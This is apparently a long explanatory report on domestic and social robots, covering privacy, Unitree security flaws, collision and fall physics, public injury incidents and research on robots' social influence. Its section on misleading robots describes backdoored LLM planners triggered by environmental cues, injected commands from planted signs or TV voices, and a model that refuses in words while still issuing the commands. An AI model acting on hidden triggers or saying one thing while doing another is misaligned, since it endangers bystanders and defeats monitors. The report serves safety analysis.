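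An earlier survey by the same two researchers, *The robot privacy paradox* (2020), found the opposite. Respondents worried most about what manufacturers would do with their data, but the benefits they expected from social robots outweighed these worries. The survey covered social robots in general, while the later experiment described a particular one, and people may take privacy more seriously when they know what a robot would do. Weiss and Schlund also asked 239 passers-by about a particular robot, Pepper, and found that concerns about privacy and data protection affected people's intention to use it.

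An analysis of 166 studies of online services, cited by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, helps to reconcile these results with the festival experiment. Across more than 75,000 participants, privacy concerns had small but real effects. They affected people's intention to use a service about as much as their actual use, but affected their intention to share information more than what they actually shared. If the same is true of robots, a privacy-conscious person may decide not to buy one, but if she does have one at home, she may tell it almost as much as anyone else would.

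### People who did not choose the robot

The owner's consent doesn't cover everyone the robot records. A plumber may learn that the robot has a camera only when it rolls into the kitchen, and a paid carer may be unable to object without losing the job. A light can show them when the robot is recording, but it doesn't give them a way to refuse.

A robot can also reveal one person's secrets to another. *What should a robot disclose about me?* explains that a robot that helps several people get along may need to know their schedules, goals and shared interests, and may disclose this information explicitly or implicitly. For example, a robot might remind a woman aloud about her antidepressants while a neighbour is visiting. It could reveal a guest's pregnancy by offering wine to everyone at the table except that guest.

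Parents usually consent on behalf of young children, but a parent may also be the person who wants to watch the child. Torras mentions the question of how children would feel if their parents always knew what they were doing. A single setting for all children would not suit both a toddler, who needs close watching near a hot stove, and a fifteen-year-old, who has good reasons to want a conversation that her parents can't replay.

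A person with dementia may agree to the robot in the morning and be frightened of it in the afternoon because they have forgotten what it is. Torras notes that how much control patients should have depends partly on their state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time. Consent signed on the day of delivery is therefore not enough. Even if a relative has given formal permission, staff should ask the resident again in simple words and send the robot away if the resident seems distressed. In a shared lounge, one resident's objection may then deprive the others of the robot, unless the home keeps some rooms free of it.

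Aryania and colleagues review studies in which people worried less when a robot turned away or told them that it was recording video. But turning away may reassure people without protecting their privacy, because the microphones still work and the robot may have a second camera. Engineers should make the robot cut power to its cameras and microphones when it turns away, so that people are right to think it has stopped recording.

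### Misleading a robot through its surroundings

Someone who tampers with a robot's inputs may be able to control its movements. A prankster could hang a false "do not drink" notice above a patient's bed, and her robot would not bring her water. A voice on the television might give an order that the robot mistakes for its owner's. In both cases the robot does the wrong thing even though its software works as designed.

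*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered a robot's planner so that particular cues in its surroundings triggered harmful actions. It also explains that chatbot filters are a poor defence because they check only the words of a command such as "move forward", which don't show whether someone is in the way. One project it reviews found that a model could refuse an order in words and still issue the commands to carry it out, which a supervisor who monitors only what the robot says would miss.

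An attacker can also reach the robot through the network. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service can change the information a robot's model receives, and so change what the robot decides and does. If the service falsely reported that a room was empty, the robot might move too fast near a child on the floor. A run-time check would catch this only if it relied on the robot's own sensors.

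### Weaknesses in commercial robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two of Unitree's four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without further human action. It was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that IEEE Spectrum knew of. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record at Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

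PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* reports that the researchers complained Unitree had shown no meaningful interest when they contacted it. After the flaw became public, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*.

In February 2026, a US government record, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reported that someone could alter a software update for Unitree's robots, which might then accept it as genuine. The flaw seemed to affect every model the company was selling. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) adds that nobody had yet publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot, so a takeover had not been demonstrated.

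In August 2026, the researcher Laflamme disclosed two further ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates one of them 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Unitree responded better this time. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the company fixed a related fault in its cloud service within about two months, paid a $5,000 reward and worked with Laflamme in a way he considered close to ideal. He had tested an attack's spread between robots on only two machines in the same room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a building full of them.

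The cloud repair stopped attackers from using the service to reach other owners' robots, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*. But when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, neither The Hacker News nor SC Media, in *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, could identify a version of the robots' own software that was confirmed to fix the flaws.

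These findings all concern one manufacturer's robots and come from researchers' demonstrations, not from attacks on customers. Other companies' robots aren't necessarily safer, since researchers may not have examined them as closely. The severity ratings measure damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of a computer system, so they are a poor guide to the risk of injury. A robot that can only nod could get the same rating as one that can swing a heavy arm.

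An attacker with full control of a robot might be able to use its cameras and limbs. They might also disable the stop button in the owner's app or remove a speed limit enforced only in software. A physical switch that cuts power to the motors is harder to disable remotely.

### Whether on-board processing solves the problem

Some companies may prefer to process everything on the robot, so that no recording leaves the home. This would keep recordings from the cloud service and most of the staff who could see them there. It would also prevent a compromised cloud service from misdirecting the robot. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 250 papers which found that replacing a robot's older speech and perception software with language models increases the risk of data leaks. Running those models on the robot should reduce that risk, if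 they are small enough for its computer.

A robot that processes video on board can still send out what it learns from the video. A camera that produces 3 megabits of compressed video a second generates about 32 gigabytes a day, and an owner might notice an upload of that size. The sentence "Anna fell twice this week" takes up 25 bytes and could go unnoticed in a routine status report, so a company could truthfully say that all video stays in the home and still learn about every fall.

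If recordings are stored on the robot rather than in the cloud, a thief, a violent partner or the robot's next owner can find them. An attacker who takes over the robot can use its sensors directly, wherever the recordings are stored. And if the maker offers remote help or trains its models on recordings from customers' homes, some recordings still have to leave the home.

On-board processing is still useful, but the robot should also store less data. Accident investigators need a log of who or what moved the arm, but they don't need a permanent video of the kitchen. The robot could overwrite its video every minute and save it only after a collision or a fall, while keeping a longer record of commands. For complete privacy, people need a cover that blocks the lenses and a switch that disconnects the microphones. A robot with covered lenses may not detect a child on the floor, so the same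 switch should also stop it from moving around.

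## The body as a source of physical harm

A robot that can't see should stop moving because its body can injure people. An animated character on a screen can swing its arms at any speed without hitting anyone. It can give dangerous advice, but the advice causes physical injury only if someone acts on it. If the program crashes, the character freezes or disappears. A robot's body has mass, and it has energy whenever it moves, stands upright or carries a charged battery. A software crash doesn't remove that energy, so a rolling robot may keep rolling and a standing one may fall over.

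### How a robot's body injures people

- In an impact, the robot walks or rolls into someone, or hits them with an arm or leg. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass at most doubles it.
- In clamping, the robot pins a person against a wall or closes a joint on their finger.
- In a fall, the robot lands on someone or pulls down something heavy. A robot lying across a dark hallway can also trip people.
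- The robot can drop or misuse an object. A 2 kg pan that falls one metre has about 20 joules (J) of energy when it lands, and it may be full of boiling water.
- Hot motors and processors can burn skin. A surface that is harmless to touch for a second may injure a resident who falls asleep against it.
- A crushed or punctured lithium battery can short-circuit, overheat and catch fire.

Clamping can be dangerous even when the robot's motors are weak, because force equals torque divided by the distance from the joint. An elbow motor that produces 30 newton-metres pushes with 75 newtons (N) at the hand, 40 cm away, which is about the weight of a 7.6 kg object. In a gap 3 cm from the joint, the same motor squeezes a finger with 1,000 N. Designers can cover such gaps or make them too wide to trap a finger.

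A robot's battery holds far more energy than any of the robot's movements involves. A half-kilowatt-hour battery stores 1.8 million joules. Almost all of this energy normally comes out slowly, but a collision can release it suddenly. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. Such sparks could ignite a carpet, though they don't prove that the battery failed.

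### The limits on contact

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard robot arms working beside people in factories may press on or strike each part of the body. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed this specification. The contact limits are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the part on complete robot applications. The figures below are from the 2016 specification.

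The specification distinguishes a lasting squeeze from a brief blow. If a robot pins someone so that she can't move away, it may press on her chest with at most 140 N. If it bumps into her and she can recoil, the limit doubles to 280 N. The specification also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A 20 N push that is gentle from a flat palm can break the skin when it comes from the tip of a knife.

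It is hard to tell from a robot's speed alone how much force a collision will produce, so the specification provides a simple model. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. Compressing a spring by a distance *x* takes a force *F* = *kx* and stores an energy of ½*kx*², which equals *F*²/2*k*. In a collision, this energy comes from the relative motion of the robot and the person. Setting the two equal gives:

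*E* = *F*²/2*k* = ½*μv*²

Here *v* is the speed at which they approach each other, and *μ* is the reduced mass, which accounts for the fact that both of them can move:

1/*μ* = 1/*m*(person) + 1/*m*(robot)

### A 30 kg robot walking into someone

Suppose a 30 kg robot walks into a person's chest. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg, which is less than the mass of the whole body because the body doesn't move as one block.

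1. The allowed energy is 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J.
2. The reduced mass is (40 × 30) / (40 + 30), or about 17.1 kg.
3. The robot reaches the allowed energy at √(2 × 1.57 / 17.1), or about 0.43 m/s.
4. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the energy is ½ × 17.1 × 1.4², or about 17 J.

The robot would therefore exceed the energy limit more than tenfold at walking speed. In the model, the peak force would be about 920 N instead of 280 N. After absorbing this energy, the chest would still be moving with the robot at 0.6 m/s, which might knock over a frail person. The contact limit doesn't cover injuries from such a fall.

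The same calculation for robots of other masses shows how much a lighter body helps. The heaviest robot in the table has the average mass of current humanoids, as given in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025).

| Robot's mass | Reduced mass | Speed at the 1.6 J limit | Energy at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s | 4.4 J |
| 30 kg | 17.1 kg | 0.43 m/s | 17 J |
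| 66 kg | 24.9 kg | 0.35 m/s | 24 J |

A person with her back to a wall can't recoil, so the force limit is 140 N, the allowed energy drops to about 0.4 J, and the robot's entire mass counts toward the collision energy. The 30 kg robot would have to approach at less than about 0.16 m/s, and its motors would have to stop pushing as soon as it touched her.

A robot's arm moving fast can do more harm than its whole body moving slowly. If a hand and forearm with an effective mass of 1 kg hit someone's chest at NEO's top hand speed of 8 m/s, the impact energy would be about 31 J, nearly twice as much as when the whole 30 kg robot walks into them.

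### Why the calculation is only illustrative

ISO wrote the limits for adult workers and robot arms, not to predict injuries from humanoids. For a fixed arm, the specification counts the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, whereas the calculation above counts the walking robot's entire mass. A real robot also bends at its joints, which may soften the impact, or keeps driving its legs forward, which may make it worse.

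A collision can exceed the limit without badly hurting anyone. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they are set well below the level of serious injury. By the same formula, a 70 kg person who walks into someone at 1.4 m/s delivers about 25 J to the chest. People who bump into each other on pavements are usually fine, partly because they are soft and put out their hands.

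For children and frail older people, however, the limits may be too high. A child has a smaller, lighter body, and an older person's bones may break more easily. Because children are shorter, an arm that would touch an adult's stomach may hit a child's face. Under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the face wherever they reasonably can, which is difficult if a robot's hands hang at the height of a toddler's head.

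Padding raises the allowed speed because it acts as a second spring. If the padding is as stiff as the chest, the combined stiffness is half that of the chest alone, so the allowed energy doubles to 3.1 J and the allowed speed rises from 0.43 to 0.6 m/s. To keep a 1.4 m/s collision within 280 N, the padding would have to compress by about 11 cm. A thin fabric cover can't compress that far, so a robot with one still has to slow down near people.

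### Falls

A fall can release much more energy than a walking collision. The energy is *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.85 m, this is about 250 J, 15 times the energy of the walking collision. A 66 kg robot with the same drop would release about 550 J.

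Not all of this energy reaches a person who is in the way. The floor and the robot's own frame absorb some of it, and the robot may only graze her. But a falling robot can hit her head, and it may be moving fast when it does. If a rigid pole 163 cm tall, the average height of the humanoids in Prather and Keller's report, fell over, its top would hit the floor at almost 7 m/s.

A robot that falls on someone can keep injuring them after it lands. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid of more than 60 kg could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath it. Even a 30 kg robot weighs about 294 N, so its full weight resting on someone's chest would exert about twice the 140 N limit. The person may be unable to push it off, and a robot without power can't get up.

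Falls are also too quick for a remote operator to prevent. Starting from rest at a lean of 5°, the pole would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds. In the earlier example, even the operator watching only one robot needed 2.2 seconds to respond. The robot's own balance controller has plenty of time to prevent the fall, provided it is working and the motors are strong enough.

### Why cutting the power may not be safe

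A safe state is a condition that a machine can be put into after a fault or a stop command and in which it harms no one. This is easy to achieve for a typical factory arm, because an emergency stop cuts the power and brakes hold the joints in place. But a humanoid on two legs has actively controlled stability, meaning that it needs constant powered control to stay upright. If someone cuts its power while it is standing next to a child, it may fall on the child.

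Prather and Keller propose a scale of mobility based on the support polygon, which is roughly the area enclosed by a robot's points of contact with the ground. A robot is statically stable if its centre of mass stays above this area.

- Level 0 robots are fixed in place.
- Level 1 robots can move but are statically stable, so they stay in a stable pose when somebody turns them off.
- Level 2 robots balance only through active control.
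- Level 3 robots also balance actively, but can step or jump to change their support polygon.
- Level 4 robots can hold on to their surroundings, for example by gripping a handrail.

A robot at a higher level can reach more places but is not necessarily safer. A Level 3 humanoid can climb stairs that a Level 1 robot cannot, but it could fall on anyone behind it if it makes an emergency stop halfway up.

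Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a Category 2 stop halts it but leaves the power on. A standing humanoid may fall after a Category 0 stop. A Category 2 stop keeps the robot upright only if the robot's balance controller works, and that controller may be the part that has failed.

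### Crouching, wheels, light bodies and soft covers

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, most of them on physical safety. Recent work emphasises sensors that help robots avoid collisions, mechanisms that give way on contact, and control software that copes with falls and hardware faults. Designers can also choose a body that does less harm when all these measures fail.

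In controlled crouching, a robot told to stop kneels or sits down before cutting power to its motors (a Category 1 stop). Lowering its centre of mass from 0.85 m to 0.35 m reduces the energy left for a fall from about 250 J to about 100 J. But crouching takes time and floor space, and it requires working motors, sensors and power. It can't help a robot that has already tripped, and it could be dangerous if the robot is holding up a patient or a child is sitting by its feet.

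A cruder option is damping. The motors resist movement without holding a position, so the joints fold more slowly and the robot sinks instead of dropping, though it may still topple sideways. Engineers can get some of this effect even without a battery, because an electric motor resists turning when its windings are short-circuited.

**Wheeled bases.** A humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy base stays upright without power, so cutting the power is usually safe on a level floor if the wheels have brakes. The robot can still tip over. Suppose a 40 kg robot has a base that extends 25 cm in front of its centre of mass, and a child hangs from its hand, 80 cm in front of the centre of mass. The robot tips if the child weighs more than 40 × 0.25 / (0.80 − 0.25), or about 18 kg, the weight of a typical five-year-old. A heavier base would resist tipping better but increase the energy of a collision.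 Wheels also can't climb stairs, and a robot that balances on two wheels needs power to stay upright, as one on two legs does.

**Low mass.** A light, short robot is safer in collisions and falls. A 5 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 20 cm releases about 10 J, a twenty-fifth of the energy of the 30 kg robot's fall. But it can't lift a laundry basket or steady an old man getting out of a chair. For a companion robot that only needs to talk and cuddle, there is little reason to accept the risks of a bigger body.

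**Soft covers** reduce the force of an impact, shield people from sharp edges and can close the gaps around joints. However, Prather and Keller found that nearly all humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic, and that the only two exceptions were 1X and Clone. A soft cover doesn't reduce the weight of a robot lying on someone, and it can trap heat from the motors.

A wheeled or small robot with soft covers seems the safer default for homes, because its safety depends less on software working during an emergency. Legs are worth their extra risk mainly where the robot has to use stairs or step over things. Even then, it makes sense to keep the robot light and slow.

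### Stop switches and the collapse in Beijing

People also need a way to stop a robot. In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back during a demonstration and began thrashing its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to struggle to switch it off. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed just before the fall.

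The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for its cause. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу* (2026) traces the footage to a video report by the Chinese news portal Cnwest, so anonymous social media accounts are not its only source. The claim about the lost connection appears in a viral post that NDTV reproduces without confirmation from the robot's maker. Neither article mentions an injury.

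If the connection did fail, a stop button on the remote control would not have worked when the staff needed it. A timer that stops the robot when the signal is lost could still have worked, but a robot also needs a physical switch on its body. A switch in the middle of the back is out of reach when the robot is lying on its back, and anyone who reaches between flailing limbs may get hurt. A switch on each side would help, as would a radio stop that doesn't share the main connection.

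The right way to stop a robot also depends on its posture. While the Beijing robot was standing, cutting the power could have made it fall. Once it was on the floor, cutting the power was probably the safest response, because it had no further to fall and only its limbs were dangerous. This kind of thrashing may happen because balance software made for a standing robot keeps making corrections that can't restore its posture. An engineer could program the motors to switch off when the torso is nearly horizontal and the sensors register an impact.

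A home robot's stop switch has to work for people without training. Someone with one arm under a fallen robot should be able to reach the switch or call out a stop command, and the robot should be light enough for another person to lift off. A single red button could start a controlled crouch when the robot is upright and cut the power when it is down, so that a frightened user wouldn't have to choose between them. But if the software that detects the robot's posture fails, the button could trigger the wrong response, so the robot should also have a separate way to cut the power completely.

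### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and estimates that the boy was about six. The robot had been punching and kicking as it moved forward across a mat, with children and parents gathered around. The boy doubled over in pain. His parent later told the newspaper Dahe Daily that the boy was fine, but complained that the staff had not reacted.

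The park's manager was operating the robot by remote control at the time, according to Chinese media reports cited in *中國兒童節驚魂* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. The park had no cordon around the performance and nobody to keep the crowd back. The exact cause of the kick has not been established, according to the *Robotics* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The manager may have chosen the kick or started a recorded routine that included it. Either would explain the kick without assuming that the robot formed a goal of its own.

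An operator can't react in time to stop a kick, so distance is better protection. Suppose a robot moves forward at 1 m/s and the operator needs 2.2 seconds to trigger the stop. The robot travels 2.2 m in that time and its leg reaches another 0.8 m, so spectators should stand at least 3 m away, plus the robot's braking distance. A barrier at that distance would protect them from most wrong moves, whatever their cause.

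### Other injuries at public shows

A Unitree robot had caused a worse injury more than six months earlier at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (China Newsweek [中国新闻周刊], 2026), it kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody produced any.

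Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) adds that the accident happened on 12 November 2025, during a kindergarten visit. The teeth were milk teeth, and the company that ran the museum has since settled with the family. Local authorities said the staff were still rehearsing and the show had not opened to the public. The accident was still avoidable, since a rehearsal of an untested routine is a particularly bad time to let children stand nearby.

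In February 2026, a robot about 1.6 m tall left its preset path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu and knocked over an older spectator in the front row. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the spectator had soft-tissue bruising and that there was no physical barrier. At a show in Shaanxi province on 21 March, a robot approached the audience with its arms swinging and hit a boy in the face as it spun round, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*.

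Some falls caused no reported injury but could easily have hurt someone. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped and then kept kicking near the performers, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X failed a side flip at an event in Hangzhou on 22 October and lost part of a leg. A part that breaks off during a flip could hit someone standing well outside the robot's reach.

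Some operators take precautions. The manager of one amusement park, whom 中国新闻周刊 gives the pseudonym Huang Nan, says that his staff ban large, fast movements while children are interacting with a robot. Each show has an operator and a safety officer, who clear the crowd before any big move. But he says that such measures are voluntary, that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it, and that nobody has settled how far away children should be or whether operators need a licence.

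### What injury data exist

Much of the public evidence on these injuries consists of news stories and databases built from them. The Urumqi kick is Incident 1536 in the AI Incident Database, which links it to five reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, whose entry *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer and caused him pain. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, so it is more useful for finding the original reports than for replacing them.

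These records show that certain accidents can happen, but not how often. An injury rate requires the number of injuries and the number of hours that robots spent near people, and a collection of news stories provides neither. A kick on video can attract reporters from several countries, while a bruise in a care home may be recorded only in the staff's logbook. Even the Xiangyang injury, which was serious and happened in a public building, became widely known only nine months later.

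More reports of injuries don't necessarily mean that robots are becoming more dangerous. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew tenfold and the number of injuries fivefold, the risk per show would halve. But rental income is only a rough measure of exposure, because prices are changing and an hour on a fenced stage is much safer than an hour in a crowd.

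Public shows are also a poor guide to the risks in homes. The robots in these cases were performing kicks, spins and flips, which a robot that folds laundry does not need to do. A home robot should move more slowly, but it may spend thousands of hours around the same people, often with no operator or safety officer present. The injuries it typically causes might be trapped fingers, falls over the robot while it is parked, and burns from spilled drinks, which popular videos are unlikely to show.

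Some experts quoted in 中国新闻周刊 want accident reports to be mandatory for robots in public places. To help prevent accidents, a report would need to include the robot's mass, speed and posture, who or what was controlling it, how far away the injured person was, and what happened when somebody tried to stop it. Companies would also have to report near misses and total hours of use, since an injury rate can't be calculated without the hours.

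## The body as a social presence

A robot's body can also affect people's safety without touching them, by changing what they believe, whether they obey the robot and how attached they become to it. A carer who trusts a robot too much may stop checking the pills it brings, and a child may copy the robot's mistakes. Voices and screen characters influence people too, so experimenters have tried to find out what the body adds.

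### Having a body, being in the room and looking human

Many comparisons of robots with screens change three things at once: whether the agent has a physical body, whether it is in the same room as the person, and whether it looks human.

| Agent | Physical body | In the same room | Looks human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot beside the person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same humanoid on live video | Yes | No | Yes |
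| Drawn human figure on a screen | No | No | Yes |
| Robot dog beside the person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voice from a speaker | Only a casing | Only the casing | No |

Comparing a humanoid in the room with the same humanoid on video shows the effect of physical presence. Comparing the humanoid on video with a drawn figure shows the effect of having a body, since the viewer sees a flat image either way. Neither comparison is perfect. For example, a robot on video usually looks smaller than one in the room and can't bump into the viewer.

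Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works on how people respond to robots and virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots or virtual characters on a screen, and people saw them more positively. People responded no differently to a robot and a virtual character when both were on a screen, so Li attributes the advantage to physical presence rather than embodiment. The body still matters, because an agent needs one to be physically present. Li compared only the direction of the effects, so the survey can't show how much presence matters.

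Researchers at Yale University tested the effect of physical presence by having a humanoid robot, either in the room or on live video, ask people to move books. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was in the room they kept further away from it and were more likely to carry out an odd request to put books in a rubbish bin. This difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to make the gestures on the video clearer, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain it. If a home robot mistakes a box of medicine for rubbish and asks a visitor to throw it away, she may be more likely to do so because the robot is standing next to her.

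Presence can also make good advice more effective. Sara Kiesler and colleagues found in 2008 that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or an on-screen character. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles under five conditions, which included advice from a robot in the room, from a video of the robot and from its voice alone. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, reports that people learned most with the robot in the room.

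The evidence that presence increases trust is weaker. The same review cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In the first study, by van Maris and colleagues, people tended to trust the robot more in later sessions, so single-session experiments may miss an effect that takes time to develop. Presence can also distract people. Powers and colleagues (2007) found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot, which would be a disadvantage for a robot that explains how to take a new medicine.

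It is also unclear whether a body makes people trust newer agents that use language models. Abu-raddaha (2026) argues in *Botson* that voice assistants often fail to gain trust because they lack gestures, gaze and posture, and presents a low-cost robot that researchers could use to test this. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust in agents that offered emotional support. Agents with only a voice averaged 7.5 out of 10, and those with a drawn human figure averaged 7.05. The difference is small compared with the variation between ratings, but it does not support the idea that a humanlike appearance increases trust.

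Much of the research on humanlike appearance doesn't use a physical robot. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of whether agents that look almost human seem eerie and lose people's trust. Only seven used physical robots, while 14 used still pictures of robots. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* mentions research suggesting that people are more embarrassed to undress in front of a humanlike robot than in front of a boxed machine. A care robot that helps people wash might therefore be better with a plain body.

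### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led each volunteer to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice.

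While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs also marked the way the volunteer had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

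Another 16 volunteers took part in variations of the experiment. People followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This is strong evidence that people sometimes follow an unreliable robot, but weak evidence of how many would. Even if 13 of 13 people follow a robot they have seen fail, as many as about one in five people in general could still refuse. The volunteers, mostly students, may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes.

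The experiment also can't show that the robot's body caused the obedience, because nobody received the same directions from a lit sign or a loudspeaker. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure. If so, its label and the time pressure may have mattered as much as its body.

### Conformity in adults and children

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. Before each person answered, several actors gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in 32% of these trials, though the right answer was obvious.

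Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with three 58 cm tall Nao robots in place of the actors. The robots had names and different voices, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. They gave the wrong answer in 12 of 18 trials. Twenty adults did the task alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The human actors made adults much less accurate, but the robots had no significant effect.

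The robots did influence children. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 did the task alone and 22 did it with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children who were alone were 87% accurate, and those with the robots were 75% accurate. When the robots and a child were both wrong, the child gave the same answer as the robots 74% of the time. There were only two wrong lines, so picking a wrong line at random would have produced a match about half the time. When the robots answered correctly, the children with them were no less accurate than those who were alone, so they weren't simply distracted.

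Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been responding to the authority of the adult who brought the robots. The experiment also had no comparison group of children who heard the answers from classmates or on-screen characters. It therefore shows that robots can lead children into obvious errors, but not that they do so more than other children would or that they need a body to do it.

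Robots can also influence adults. Asch's task measures normative influence, where people go along with a group to be accepted. In informational influence, people change their answer because they think someone else knows better. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, cite research in which humans had more normative influence on people than machines did, but humans, robots and computers had similar informational influence. An adult who trusts her own eyes about the length of a line might still believe a robot about her medicine, and might believe a computer just as readily.

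The same researchers had 22 secondary-school students solve a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot with a humanlike head. All the students found evidence for the right solution, but the robot then argued for a wrong one. Three students accepted the wrong solution immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight resisted. It is worrying that 14 of the 22 gave in, but the study had no comparison group, so the students might have given in to a confident text program just as often.

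A robot can also encourage people to take risks. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* mentions an experiment by Hanoch and colleagues in which students inflated a virtual balloon. The larger it grew, the more they earned, but it could burst at any time. Students took more risks when a robot urged them on, but its silent presence alone did not have this effect.

### Friendly and stressed robots

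People may trust a robot's competence because it seems attentive. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that helped to decipher a code. The dog either found useful cubes or made frequent errors. It was also either attentive, following the student and doing a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube, or inattentive, keeping its distance and ignoring her. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

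Students trusted the inattentive dog's abilities much less when it made errors than when it did well, but they trusted the attentive dog that made errors about as much as a competent one. The results come from questionnaires, so the students might still have checked the dog's work if a mistake could have hurt them. The finding is still a warning for designers, because a robot can follow its owner and celebrate her successes without being any better at noticing that the stove is on.

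A robot can also affect people's opinions by appearing to have emotions. In Scheutz and Crowell's experiment, participants guided a robot to a place where it could transmit data, and it warned them twice that its battery was low and that they had to hurry. The robot's stressed voice made them more favourable to robot autonomy.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People answered five questions before and after the task, and the result comes from only one of them (p = .01). A standard correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value to about .05. The analysis also seems to treat each person's answers as independent of one another, as in the disobedience experiment.

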